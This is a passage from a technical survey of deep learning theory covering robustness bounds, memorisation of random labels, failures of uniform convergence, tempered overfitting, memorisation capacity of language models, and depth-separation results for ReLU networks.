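Noise is another possible cause. Bubeck and Sellke's law concerns training error, and they called its connection to robust test error a "fantastic" open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove that if an L-Lipschitz function has a training error of σ² − ε, moving each input by up to r raises its error on the sample to at most (√(σ² − ε) + L·r)². The robust population error is at least σ², so for small L·r it exceeds the robust error on the sample. With σ² = 0.25, ε = 0.2 and L·r = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.145. But the guaranteed gap is largest at r = 0, where it equals ε, so it reflects fitting noise more than any difficulty with robustness.

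### Whether real data are this hard

Yang and colleagues argued in 2020 that they are not. They found that the classes in real image datasets are well separated, by much more than the usual size of adversarial changes. For two classes A and B at least 2ε apart, the function

(distance to B − distance to A) / (distance to B + distance to A)

has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/ε, and its sign is right everywhere within any radius below ε of the data. Yang and colleagues concluded that current training methods are at fault. Li and colleagues reply that such a function can exist and still be too complex for a network of moderate size.

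Which side is right about images depends on their effective dimension. The hard example needs classes that fill a grid in d − 1 dimensions, and images probably occupy far fewer dimensions. Li and colleagues cite evidence that about ten numbers can describe a 784-pixel MNIST digit. For data on a smooth k-dimensional surface, they prove that a network of size exponential in k, up to a factor of log d in the exponent, can reach zero robust error, and that some classes need at least order (2ε√(d/k))^(−k/2) parameters. With k = 10, d = 784 and a separation of 0.1 in the most different pixel, this lower bound is about 2, and it is smaller for larger separations, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a gap for digits like these.

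Von Berg and colleagues note that if the data are isoperimetric on such a surface, the surface's dimension also replaces d in the smoothness law. For MNIST's 60,000 training images, this would reduce n·d from 47 million to 600,000.

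## What fitting random labels says about generalisation

The memorisation theorems prove that suitable weights exist. In 2016 Zhang and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training finds them, by giving standard image classifiers labels unrelated to the images.

### The experiments

Zhang et al. (2017) replaced the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR10 training images with random ones and kept the training settings unchanged. They used stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a small batch of examples. A small version of Inception, a convolutional network for images, fitted every random label. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about chance level for ten classes.

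| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% to 89.31% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% to 81.22% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% to 53.35% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.39% to 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

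All four networks reached a training accuracy of at least 99.8% on the true labels. The ranges cover runs with and without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and, for the two convolutional networks, also runs with and without random cropping of the images.

On ImageNet, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels for 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, without tuning for the new task. With the true labels and no regularisation, the same network classified 99.53% of the training images and 59.80% of the test images correctly. With weight decay and dropout added, which switches off random units during training, it still reached 91.18% training accuracy on the random labels.

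Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones. The CIFAR10 networks also fitted images of pure noise, and started to converge on them sooner than on real images with random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, training error stayed at zero and test error rose steadily to 90% as the share of random labels increased.

### The argument against class-wide bounds

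The argument has four steps:

1. A run on true labels and a run on random labels can share the architecture, the images, the sample size and the training settings.
2. Both runs reach zero training error, but their generalisation gaps differ greatly. For Inception on CIFAR10 the gap is 11 to 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 points with random ones.
3. A bound on the gap that depends only on what the runs share has the same value for both.
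4. To hold for the random labels, this value must be at least 0.90, which makes the bound nearly useless for the true labels.

VC dimension depends only on the architecture, so the argument covers it. It also covers Rademacher complexity, which takes the images into account. To compute Rademacher complexity, we toss a coin for each image to get a sign σᵢ = ±1, find the function h in the class that maximises the average of σᵢ·h(xᵢ), and average this maximum over many rounds of tosses. The result is zero for a single function and 1 for a class that can fit every pattern of signs. The standard bound on the generalisation gap is at least as large as the Rademacher complexity, so it is vacuous for a class that fits random labels.

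Uniform stability, the third measure that Zhang and colleagues discuss, is the most that a trained network's loss can change when one training example is replaced by another. It is a worst-case property of the algorithm and does not depend on the labels, so it cannot distinguish the two runs either.

The classical bounds were already too large to help, because Inception has 33 parameters per image. The random-label results also rule out making these bounds useful by tightening the proofs or by showing that the class is simpler than its parameter count suggests. If a class can produce at least half of all two-class labellings of 50,000 images, then by a lemma usually credited to Sauer it shatters some set of 25,000 of them.

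### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

The 2n + d theorem guarantees only that weights fitting the sample exist, and it covers none of the networks in the table. The network with one hidden layer has 512 units, about a hundredth of the number the theorem requires. Smaller constructions exist, but they require the points to be in general position. The evidence that these networks can fit random labels comes from the experiments.

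The experiments show that gradient descent, with its usual settings, finds weights that fit random labels. This is a stronger obstacle to class-wide bounds than the theorem, because even if we discard every function that gradient descent never reaches on any labels, the remaining class still fits random labels. But the experiments cover only a few datasets and random draws of the labels, whereas the theorem covers every dataset and labelling.

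Zhang and colleagues also concluded that whatever makes optimisation easy must differ from what makes networks generalise, because optimisation remained easy even when the resulting network could not generalise.

### A large class can still contain a good fit

Uniform convergence is sufficient but not necessary for a small generalisation gap. When it fails, some function in the class has a large gap on some samples, but training may still return a function without one, as it did for Inception on true labels. No function of the image predicts random labels better than chance, so failing to generalise on them is no evidence that a network will fail on labels that do depend on the image.

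Much simpler models behave the same way. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST's handwritten digits exactly with a kernel method, which amounts to solving one linear system with an equation per image. This took under three minutes and gave a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with a fixed wavelet transform lowered the error to 0.6%. On CIFAR10, an exact fit had a test error of 46% on raw pixels and 17% on features from a convolutional network with random filters. Regularisation lowered the 17% to 15%.

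In these linear problems, infinitely many weight vectors fit the sample, and gradient descent from zero converges to the shortest one. A class-wide bound does not account for this implicit preference. But the length of the weight vector does not predict the error well. On MNIST, the wavelet transform halved the test error but increased the length from about 220 to 390.

### Restricting the class to what training returns

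The argument does not rule out bounds that depend on the trained weights, or bounds that apply uniform convergence only to the functions that training returns on the given data. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) identifies problems with both.

When depth-5 networks of width 1,024 were trained on MNIST samples of different sizes m, the test error fell roughly like m^(−0.43), but two published generalisation bounds based on the size of the weights grew at least like m^0.68. As the sample grew, the weights moved further from their starting values and the product of the layer norms increased. The bounds behaved better when gradient descent used larger batches.

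Their theorem uses a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates, with D much larger than m. For a label y of +1 or −1, the signal part is 2y·u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noise coordinates are independent normal variables with variance 32/D. The weights start at zero, and training sets them to the sum of all training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

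Suppose D = 1,000m and each output is multiplied by the correct label, so that a positive number means a correct answer. On a fresh input, the signal contributes 4 and the noise contributes a random term with a standard deviation of about 1, so the classifier errs on about one input in 25,000. On a training input, the noise contributes about 32 more because the weights include that input's noise vector, which brings the output to about 36.

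If we reverse the sign of the noise part of every training input, the output becomes 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets the whole altered sample wrong. The altered sample is exactly as likely as the original. A uniform convergence bound must hold for every typical sample and every function that training returns on typical samples. This includes pairing the classifier, which has almost no population error, with the altered sample, on which its error is 100%, so the bound is close to 1.

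Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a depth-2 ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Test error fell as the training sample grew, but when they moved every training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, the network misclassified all of the moved points.

In these examples, the classifier does worse on the altered sample than on the distribution, which is the harmless direction of error. A bound that only limited how far population error can exceed training error would not be affected by these examples. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this, but argue that the existing tools are in effect two-sided, including those usually stated as one-sided. They also leave open whether uniform convergence works for training with explicit regularisation.

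### Fitting wrong labels without much harm

Real labels contain mistakes, and a network with zero training error has fitted those too. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) uses three terms for the result. Overfitting is benign if the population error still approaches the best possible, catastrophic if the error is no lower than that of a trivial guess, and tempered if it lies in between.

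The linear classifier above can overfit benignly. Suppose we flip 10% of the training labels. On fresh inputs, the signal then contributes 3.2 instead of 4, and the classifier still misclassifies only about one in 1,300. On a training input with a flipped label, the signal contributes 3.2 against the wrong label and the noise part contributes 32 towards it, so the classifier fits the wrong label. It fits each wrong label using a separate direction in which fresh inputs have almost no component.

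Benign overfitting requires many more dimensions than examples. Harel and colleagues report that all the proofs of it they survey, for linear models and for non-linear networks, assume that the input dimension exceeds the sample size. CIFAR10 has far more training images than dimensions, so these proofs do not cover it. Experiments on classification suggest that non-linear networks overfit in a tempered way, which is consistent with the steady rise of test error in the experiments with partly random labels.

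### Random networks and narrow teachers

Gradient descent may not be responsible for generalisation. In small experiments in 2023, Chiang and colleagues repeatedly drew a network's weights at random until the network fitted the sample. They found that networks chosen this way generalised about as well as trained ones. The samples had at most a few dozen examples, because the number of draws needed grows too quickly with sample size.

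Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved that this procedure generalises if a narrow network, called the teacher, computes the target. Let p be the probability that a random network computes the same function as the teacher. The search then takes about 1/p draws at most. We can imagine drawing the whole list of networks before seeing the data, so the learner in effect chooses from a class of only 1/p functions. A population error below ε, with probability 1 − δ, then takes at most

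(ln(1/p) + 3·ln(2/δ)) / ε

examples.

The probability p is larger than one might expect because wide networks are redundant. Suppose each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, and each unit also has a scaling factor, as in networks with batch normalisation. A wide student network computes the teacher's function if some of its units copy the teacher's and the scaling factors of the rest are zero. The incoming weights of the switched-off units can then have any value. So ln(1/p) is at most ln Q times the sum of the number of teacher weights and twice the number of student units.

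For example, a student with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and 8-bit weights has about 1.1 million parameters, and a teacher with two hidden layers of 20 units has 2,420 weights. For a population error of 5% with 99% confidence, the bound is about 713,000 examples, whereas counting every possible student gives about 123 million. Doubling the student's width nearly quadruples its parameters but raises the bound only to 1.16 million.

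This result distinguishes the two runs in the random-label experiment, which differ only in their labels. The probability p that a random network fits the labels averages 2^(−n) over all two-class labellings of n points. For random labels, ln(1/p) is therefore typically at least about 0.69n, so the guaranteed error stays at about 0.69 or above however large n is.

Nobody knows whether real tasks have narrow teachers. Buzaglo and colleagues applied their bound to ResNet50, a standard image network with about 25% error on ImageNet. They calculated that the bound would account for this error if a network with a twentieth of ResNet50's channels in each layer, or about 159,000 parameters, could classify the images perfectly. They note that this is hard to check, because training may fail to find such a small network even if it exists.

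### Real-valued weights

The proof needs weights with finitely many values, because exact copies of a teacher have zero volume among networks with real weights. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, remove this restriction for ReLU networks of any depth. They draw uniformly from all weights in a bounded range that fit the sample to within a tolerance τ. If a network of width w with d hidden layers approximates the target to within τ/2, then a random fitting network of width W with D hidden layers is off by more than τ on a share of fresh inputs of order at most

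w·d·W·D / n,

up to logarithms and factors for the number of inputs and outputs. The VC dimension of the larger network is of order W²D². For w = 10, d = 5, W = 1,000 and D = 20, these numbers are 1 million and 400 million.

The factor d is there because the effect of small changes to the weights can grow from layer to layer. The proof counts all networks near a copy of the small one, so these networks must compute nearly the same function as the small one. For small networks that are less sensitive to such changes, the factor can be much smaller.

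### Noisy labels

If some labels are wrong, no narrow teacher fits the sample. Harel and colleagues handle this case for networks of threshold units with weights of 0 or 1. A teacher labels binary inputs, and each label flips with probability ε. A network can fit the sample by copying the teacher and memorising which labels are flipped. Listing the flips for N examples takes about N·H(ε) bits, where

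H(ε) = −ε·log₂ ε − (1 − ε)·log₂(1 − ε).

Harel and colleagues construct a memorising network with about that many one-bit weights, plus terms that matter less as N grows. For ε = 10% this is 0.47 weights per example. The packing constructions with √N parameters do not help here, because their weights have so many digits that they take more than N bits in total.

A counting argument then limits the error of the smallest network that fits. There are about 2^(N·H(ε)) networks of this size, and a network with population error q fits N random examples with probability (1 − q)^N, so probably none of them with q above 1 − 2^(−H(ε)) fits the sample. For ε = 10% this limit is 28%, and it holds even if the flips depend on the inputs.

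For independent flips, Harel and colleagues prove that the error on fresh labels with the same noise is close to 2ε(1 − ε), or 18% when ε is 10%. The best possible error is 10%. The fitted network disagrees with the teacher on about 10% of fresh inputs, the same share as in the sample, so overfitting is tempered. A random network that fits the sample has about the same error, even with far more weights than examples, as long as it has few units compared with N.

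The conditions are demanding. The networks must have depth at least 16, and the sample must be larger than the fourth power of the teacher's number of units. For a teacher with 30 units, that is 810,000 examples before counting constants and logarithmic factors.

Madhow and Wang also let an adversary change m labels, and bound the error by order W(wD + m)d/n. If m is a fixed share of n, then for deep enough networks and enough data the bound becomes that share times W, up to logarithms, so for W = 1,000 it is vacuous unless fewer than one label in a thousand is changed.

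Both proofs build a small network from two parts. One part computes the target function on all inputs, and its size depends on how large a network is needed to represent that function. The other part memorises the wrong labels, and a finite-sample result gives its size.

### Fitting networks that fail

Some networks that fit the sample generalise badly, however large the sample. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks*, study two-class data in which points from different classes are separated by a minimum distance. For any fixed width, they give a distribution on which every network of that width is right on at most 51% of fresh inputs. This result applies to the packing networks, which have width 12.

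A second theorem covers any distribution with a bounded density. For every sample, some network with about √N parameters fits the sample but is right on at most 51% of fresh inputs. The proof modifies the packing construction to mislabel as many inputs outside the sample as possible. The theorem does not imply that training finds such networks. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that these bad fits are rare among random networks, given a narrow teacher and enough data.

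Yu and colleagues also show that for each distribution D there is a number N_D such that networks with N_D parameters can, with probability 1, fit samples of any size drawn from D. Order N_D² examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for any network of this size that fits its sample to generalise, because the VC dimension of a network with p parameters is at most of order p². No method that fits its sample exactly can generalise from fewer examples on every distribution, again up to logarithmic factors. For some distributions, the number of examples needed is exponential in the input dimension.

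Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method always finds a fitting network with at most N_D parameters. Yu and colleagues give an efficient method that generalises with enough data. It uses on the order of N² parameters per input dimension and is less accurate than gradient descent on CIFAR10.

### The size of the target

In each of these results, the amount of data depends on the size of a network that represents the target, which is a property of the target function over its whole domain. The number N_D is defined in terms of finite samples, but networks of that size can fit samples of any size, so their approximation error is zero.

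Approximation theorems therefore yield generalisation theorems. Madhow and Wang derive one for functions with β bounded derivatives on a p-dimensional cube, using a known bound on the size of the networks that approximate them. The average error of a random network that fits the sample, with its output clipped to the target's range, falls like n^(−β/(β + 2p)), where n is the sample size. With ten inputs, halving the error takes about 2,000 times as much data if β = 2 and eight times as much if β = 10.

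Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object to explanations that credit generalisation to the simplicity of the fitted model. Theorems in classical theory connect the simplicity of a class of models with a small gap between training and test error. They find no such theorem for properties of a single model, such as a small norm or a short description, and argue that the word "simplicity" hides this missing step.

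The narrow-teacher results partly answer this objection by proving a connection, but only under the assumption that a small network computes the target exactly or nearly so. This empirical assumption remains unproved for images and text.

### Bits per parameter in language models

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) repeated the random-label test on language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word). They trained small GPT-type models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each string contains 704 random bits, which a model can predict better than chance only by memorising them. As the number of strings grew, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, or one string for every 200 parameters. By the same measure, the Inception network memorised only about 0.1 bits per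 parameter when it fitted the random CIFAR10 labels.

Storing the weights with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. The packing constructions store more labels by using more digits, but gradient descent made little use of them. Like other capacities measured through training, these figures are lower bounds.

Other measurements differ. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 for small transformers on random data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter to estimate the sizes of models whose developers do not publish them.

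The models that Morris and colleagues trained on real text memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. Test loss rose as the amount of data approached capacity. Once the data exceeded it, test loss fell and the models memorised less about each passage. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that cannot store each passage separately has to store what the passages have in common.

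Large language models are far beyond that point. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, or about 1,900 tokens per parameter, whereas Inception had 33 parameters per image. The language model cannot fit that many random tokens, so the argument against class-wide bounds does not apply to it directly. If its weights are 16-bit, they have 2^(128 billion) possible settings. If the tokens were independent draws, Hoeffding's inequality would put the training and population error rates of next-token prediction within about 5.4 percentage points of each other for all these settings at once. But tokens in the same document are not independent, and if we count each 1,000-token document as one draw, the bound rises above 1 and is vacuous again.

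## What depth separation says about generalisation

Delalleau and Bengio gave two reasons in 2011 for wanting a compact network. It takes less memory and runs faster, and "better generalization is expected" for a given number of samples and amount of computing power. They did not prove the claim about generalisation, which depends on how one measures the size of a network and on whether training finds the compact network.

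### Samples

If an architecture can compute the target, its approximation error is zero, and its VC dimension gives an upper bound on the number of examples needed to get close to the target. Telgarsky noted in 2015 that, because this dimension grows only polynomially with the size of a ReLU network, using exponentially fewer units also reduces the number of examples needed.

The tent map composed 40 times, T⁴⁰, has 2⁴⁰ line segments between 0 and 1, or about 1.1 trillion. An architecture with 40 hidden layers of three ReLU units can compute it with 477 parameters. Suppose we draw inputs uniformly, label each by whether T⁴⁰ is at least ½ there, and choose any weights for this architecture that reproduce all the labels. The pairing argument that bounded the training error of shallow networks, combined with the labelling count of Bartlett and colleagues, shows that 27 million draws are enough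 for a population error below 5% with 99% confidence.

Those draws fall in about one of every 40,000 segments. The learner does not need draws from the other segments, because the draws only have to rule out the other functions that 477 parameters can produce. A depth-2 network with one unit per draw fits the same labels but is wrong on at least 49.99% of fresh inputs.

Telgarsky's warning about Lipschitz constants applies here. Learning an arbitrary function as steep as T⁴⁰ takes on the order of a trillion draws, about one per segment.

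The saving depends on the target being in the class. If the target is simple enough for both architectures, depth makes the guarantee worse. A depth-2 network with 477 parameters and one input has 159 units, and its predicted label changes at most 160 times, so its VC dimension is at most 161. The known upper bound for the deep architecture is more than a thousand times larger. Delalleau and Bengio cite the no-free-lunch theorems, under which no architecture is best for every problem.

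### Counting weights instead of units

For networks with more parameters than training examples, counting units gives no useful guarantee of generalisation, so theorists often measure the size of the weights instead. One such measure is the path norm, which is the sum of one product for each path from the first hidden layer to the output. Each product multiplies the absolute values of the weights along the path, counting the first unit's input weights and bias as one factor. A function's path norm at a given depth is the smallest path norm of any network of that depth, whatever its width, that computes the function.

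Nakhleh and Nowak prove that the norm of Tᵏ is at least (2ᵏ − 1)·2ᵏ at every depth. At depth 2, a lower bound follows from the bends in Tᵏ. There are 2ᵏ − 1 of them between 0 and 1, and the slope changes by 2ᵏ⁺¹ at each. A unit in a depth-2 network adds one bend, and its path product is at least as large as the change in slope. The norm is therefore at least the sum of these changes, (2ᵏ − 1)·2ᵏ⁺¹.

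Extra layers can at most halve this. Each layer takes weighted sums of the functions before it and applies the ReLU. If the absolute weights add up to at most 1, a weighted sum cannot have more total slope change than the function in it that has the most. The ReLU sets the parts below zero to zero, which removes the bends there and adds new ones at the crossings. Where a function falls below zero with slope −a and comes back up with slope b, its slope must change by at least a + b in between. The clipped function is flat there and has bends of a and b at the two crossings, so its total slope change is no larger.

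The exception is a dip that runs off the end of the interval, since the crossing adds a bend and nothing offsets it. Nakhleh and Nowak handle this by adding to the total slope change a term for the function's value and slope at each end of [−1, 1]. This sum never increases under the ReLU and is at most 2 for the affine functions that enter the first layer, so a function of norm 1 at any depth has norm at most 2 at depth 2. They also give examples showing that the factor of 2 cannot be improved.

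How much depth helps with 20 tents therefore depends on the measure:

| Size of a network that computes T²⁰ | 20 hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU units | 60 | At least 1,048,575 |
| Sum of squared weights | About 1,400 | At least 4.4 trillion |
| Path norm | At least 1.1 trillion | At least 2.2 trillion |

The second row differs from the third because the sum of squared weights doesn't reflect how scaling compounds across layers. Doubling every weight in a network of depth L without biases multiplies the output by 2ᴸ but the sum of squares by only 4. The deep sawtooth network amplifies its signal a little in every layer, which adds little to the sum of squares but greatly increases the path norm.

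A function with a large norm is not necessarily hard to learn, as the 27 million draws for T⁴⁰ show, but the norm matters if the learner prefers small ones. Suppose the learner returns the network with the smallest path norm among all networks of a given depth that fit the sample, and the sample consists of n evenly spaced points of T²⁰ between 0 and 1. Joining the points by straight lines gives a function with slopes of at most n and a total slope change of at most 2n². A depth-2 network can compute this function with a norm of at most 2n², and deeper networks can do so with no larger norm. T²⁰ has a norm of at least 1.1 trillion, so the learner cannot return it until n reaches about 741,000. For k tents this number is of order 2ᵏ, and greater depth does not reduce it.

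With several inputs, greater depth does add functions with a finite norm. A pyramid such as max(1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, 0) has a finite norm at depth 3 but an infinite one at depth 2, because its creases end, like those of max(0, x, y). Nakhleh and Nowak note that little is known about which other functions have a finite norm only once depth reaches 3.

### A separation measured in samples

For some targets of many variables, a second hidden layer lowers the norm exponentially, which produces the gap in sample sizes that Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues proved in *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks*. They measure a network's norm by the sum of its squared weights divided by its depth, which is what weight decay penalises, up to a constant. A function's norm at a given depth is the lowest norm of any network of that depth that computes it.

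The input is a pair of independent random unit vectors x and x′ in d dimensions. The target is a sawtooth with 3d cycles, applied to √d·⟨x, x′⟩ and set to zero when that number is outside [−1, 1]. It is close to the target Daniely used to separate depth 3 from depth 2 by width.

Parkinson and colleagues first show that an accurate depth-2 network must have a representation cost exponential in d. Any depth-2 network with representation cost R is within ε of one with little more than 3R²/ε² units and weights of modest size, which can be found by sampling units from the original network in proportion to their weights. If an accurate network had a low representation cost, there would therefore also be a narrow accurate network, which an argument like Daniely's rules out.

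The proof then uses a memorisation result: with probability at least ½, some depth-2 network fits all n sample points exactly with cost at most 32√2·n^((d+3)/(d−1)), which is about 45n for large d. A learner that trades off training error against cost never returns a network with higher cost than this one, because the fitting network would have lower cost and no more training error. Unless n is exponential in d, any network the learner returns therefore has too low a cost to be accurate.

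The proof of the lower bound on population error uses a theorem about fitting a finite sample. A depth-2 network can fit the labels with less complexity than it needs to represent the true target, so a learner that favours low complexity does not choose the target. Even an ideal depth-2 learner that sets the trade-off between fit and complexity using knowledge of the population error has an expected squared error of at least 0.0001. This is small next to the error of roughly 0.2 from always outputting zero, so the theorem does not show that the depth-2 learner does badly in absolute terms.

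A depth-3 network approximates the inner product with its first hidden layer and computes the sawtooth with its second, and its cost is of order d^(5/2). For depth-3 networks of cost R, the norm bounds of Neyshabur and colleagues limit the gap between training and population error, with probability 1 − δ, to order R³·√(log(1/δ)/n), where n is the sample size. With R of order d^(5/2), a sample size of order d¹⁵·log(1/δ)/ε² is enough for an error of ε.

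The exponent in d¹⁵ is very large. Even if the depth-2 learner needed 2ᵈ samples, that number would exceed d¹⁵ only from about d = 100. The proof gives 2^(C₁d), where the constant C₁ is unspecified. Parkinson and colleagues call their bounds loose and conjecture that depth 3 needs far fewer samples.

The same tools show why depth 2 never has a similarly large advantage over depth 3 on inputs of this kind. Suppose that the ideal depth-2 learner succeeds with m samples. The network it returns has a norm no larger than that of a network that fits those m points, so there is an accurate depth-2 network with small norm. Adding a layer that passes its input on unchanged turns it into a depth-3 network with small norm, and the norm bounds then guarantee that the depth-3 learner succeeds. For large d, the guarantee requires on the order of (d + m)⁶/ε² samples, so depth 3 could still need a large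 power of the number of samples that depth 2 needs.

Nakhleh and Nowak attribute separations of this type to the same repeated scaling. That explains the sawtooth, where the number of layers grows, but much less of the gap between depths 2 and 3. By their inequality, a depth-3 network of cost R has a path norm of at most about R^(3/2), so depth-3 networks with a polynomial path norm can also closely approximate the targets of Parkinson and colleagues. At depth 2 the two measures agree up to a constant factor, so the path norm there must still be exponential. The gap therefore remains exponential when measured by path norm.

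### Finding the deep network

All of these sample counts assume a learner that finds the best network in its class. Delalleau and Bengio state that standard optimisation is not guaranteed to do this, even when an efficient deep representation exists.

In an early experiment, Chatziafratis, Panageas and colleagues (2019) tested this on an easy sawtooth. For *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem*, they placed 8,000 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 and switched the label after every thousand. They trained networks with one to five hidden layers of six ReLU units for 200 passes over the data. Training accuracy improved with depth and reached 99.04% with five hidden layers. They overfitted the training points on purpose because they wanted to test representation, not generalisation.

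The experiment does not really test representation either, because the shallowest network could have classified every point correctly with suitable weights. The labels change seven times, and that network's one hidden layer of six units gives it seven linear pieces, each of which can cross the threshold once. Its errors therefore came from training. Chatziafratis and colleagues avoided the harder version, with one point per label, because very narrow deep networks are difficult to train on so few points.

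Gradient descent fails on harder sawtooths for a more basic reason. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* that gradient descent on a deep network makes almost no progress on a target that depth-3 networks cannot even weakly approximate. Weak approximation means beating a trivial predictor by a margin that shrinks no faster than one over a polynomial. For labels of ±1, the paper uses the hinge loss, max(1 − label × output, 0), which is 1 for a network that always outputs zero.

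The proof bounds the gradient. Early in training, the gradient for each weight is, up to sign, the average over inputs of the label times the derivative of the network's output with respect to that weight. As a function of the input, this derivative is Lipschitz near a standard random initialisation, so a depth-3 network can approximate it. If the target is nearly uncorrelated with all such networks, it is nearly uncorrelated with every derivative, and the gradient is close to zero in every coordinate. The weights then hardly move, so the same argument can be repeated for any polynomial number of steps.

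Suppose a sawtooth label alternates between 1 and −1 on intervals of width 2⁻ᵏ, and the derivative changes at a rate of at most ℓ. The derivative differs by at most ℓ·2⁻ᵏ between matching points of two neighbouring intervals, so their contributions to the average of the label times the derivative nearly cancel. That average is at most ℓ·2⁻ᵏ/2 in absolute value. With ℓ = 1, this bound is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ for k = 20 and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ for k = 50, the latter being close to the rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic.

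A gradient computed from a sample is larger than this, but most of it is noise. If the derivative on a single draw is typically of size 1, the average over n draws fluctuates by about 1/√n, so for k = 20 the signal stands out only after about 4 trillion draws. By the VC argument above, far fewer draws, about 6.3 million, are enough to determine T²⁰ to within 5% error, provided that some method can search the 237-parameter class for the weights.

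Malach and colleagues strengthen Telgarsky's lower bound and then apply the theorem to this target. With k = 100, for example, every network with ten layers of 50 units misclassifies at least 49.9999% of inputs. A network of depth 100 can represent the target exactly, but gradient descent on that network does not learn it.

### How far the negative result extends

The theorem covers gradient descent that uses the exact gradient of the population loss, and Malach and colleagues sketch an extension to noisy gradients. They do not cover stochastic gradient descent on individual examples. They explain that a proof of failure for this case would have to rest on unproved assumptions, such as those in cryptography, because Abbe and Sandon showed in 2020 that neural networks trained on one example at a time can imitate any polynomial-time learning algorithm. The theorem also requires a differentiable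 activation, which excludes ReLU, though Malach and colleagues believe the proof can be adapted.

A more important limit is that the theorem requires depth-3 networks to fail even when their width is exponential in the number of inputs d. The result is therefore useful mainly when d is fixed and the target becomes steeper. It does not apply to the targets of Eldan and Shamir or of Daniely, which depth-2 networks seem able to approximate weakly. Malach and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent on deeper networks can learn those targets to high accuracy.

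They get a sharper result for statistical-query algorithms, which learn about the data only through averages, each known up to a small error. Gradient descent with noisy gradients is one example. Such an algorithm can weakly learn a family of targets efficiently if and only if some fixed list of polynomially many features can weakly approximate every target in the family by weighted sums with weights of polynomial size.

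Parity functions are hard for statistical-query algorithms to learn, even though a small number of samples is enough to identify them. A parity function multiplies some subset of n inputs that are each 1 or −1. For n = 100 there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them, and any two disagree on half of all inputs. A wrong one therefore agrees with m random examples with probability 2⁻ᵐ, so 107 examples are enough to single out the right one with 99% confidence. Solving a system of linear equations then finds it. But different parities are uncorrelated, so the answer to a statistical query is almost the same for nearly all of them, and no efficient statistical-query algorithm learns the family. Depth-2 networks of polynomial width can represent every parity, so the difficulty doesn't come from a lack of depth.

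A related family does separate depths 2 and 3. Each function in it takes two n-bit strings and computes their inner product mod 2 over a fixed subset of the positions. Depth-3 networks of polynomial width can compute all of these functions, but depth-2 networks of polynomial width cannot even weakly approximate those whose subset contains a constant fraction of the positions. No efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn this family, whatever network it trains.

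These results are about families of functions because an algorithm that always returns the same function trivially learns that function. Malach and colleagues conjecture more generally that no statistical-query algorithm can learn a sufficiently rich family of targets that small shallow networks fail to approximate. If so, a depth separation can help in practice only when shallow networks can partly approximate the target.

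### Targets that gradient methods can learn

Gradient descent can train a deeper network to learn some functions that a shallower network would need exponential width to approximate. Safran and Lee, in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (2021), studied the function that is 1 inside a ball, whose radius is between 1 and 2, and 0 outside it. For certain heavy-tailed distributions of d-dimensional inputs, a network with a single layer of nonlinear units needs width exponential in d to approximate this function with an error below order d⁻⁴. Under assumptions on the data, gradient descent on a network with two nonlinear layers reaches an arbitrarily small population error.

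Safran and Lee simplify the training procedure by keeping the hidden layer at its random initial weights and training only the rest. Their lower bound is also weak in high dimensions. For d = 100, d⁻⁴ is 10⁻⁸, so a shallow network of modest size could come very close to the target without contradicting the theorem. For a different sequence of distributions, they show that standard gradient descent on a depth-2 network almost always gets stuck at a constant error.

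Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, proved the first such result in which the better network has more than a fixed number of layers. The inputs are d values of 1 or −1, where d is a power of 2. In the simplest case, the target is a weighted sum of

- products of pairs, x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + …,
- products of four, x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈ + …,

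and so on, doubling each time, up to the product of all d inputs. The weights give every level the same share of the mean square. With d = 1,024 there are ten levels, and the top one is a single product of 1,024 factors.

That top product alone would be as hard to find as any parity, but the lowest level is easy. A product of two such inputs equals |x₁ + x₂| − 1, so a depth-2 ReLU network with 1,024 units computes all 512 pair products exactly and accounts for a tenth of the target's mean square. Once a learner has the pair products, each product of four is a product of two known features, and products of eight can be built from products of four in the same way.

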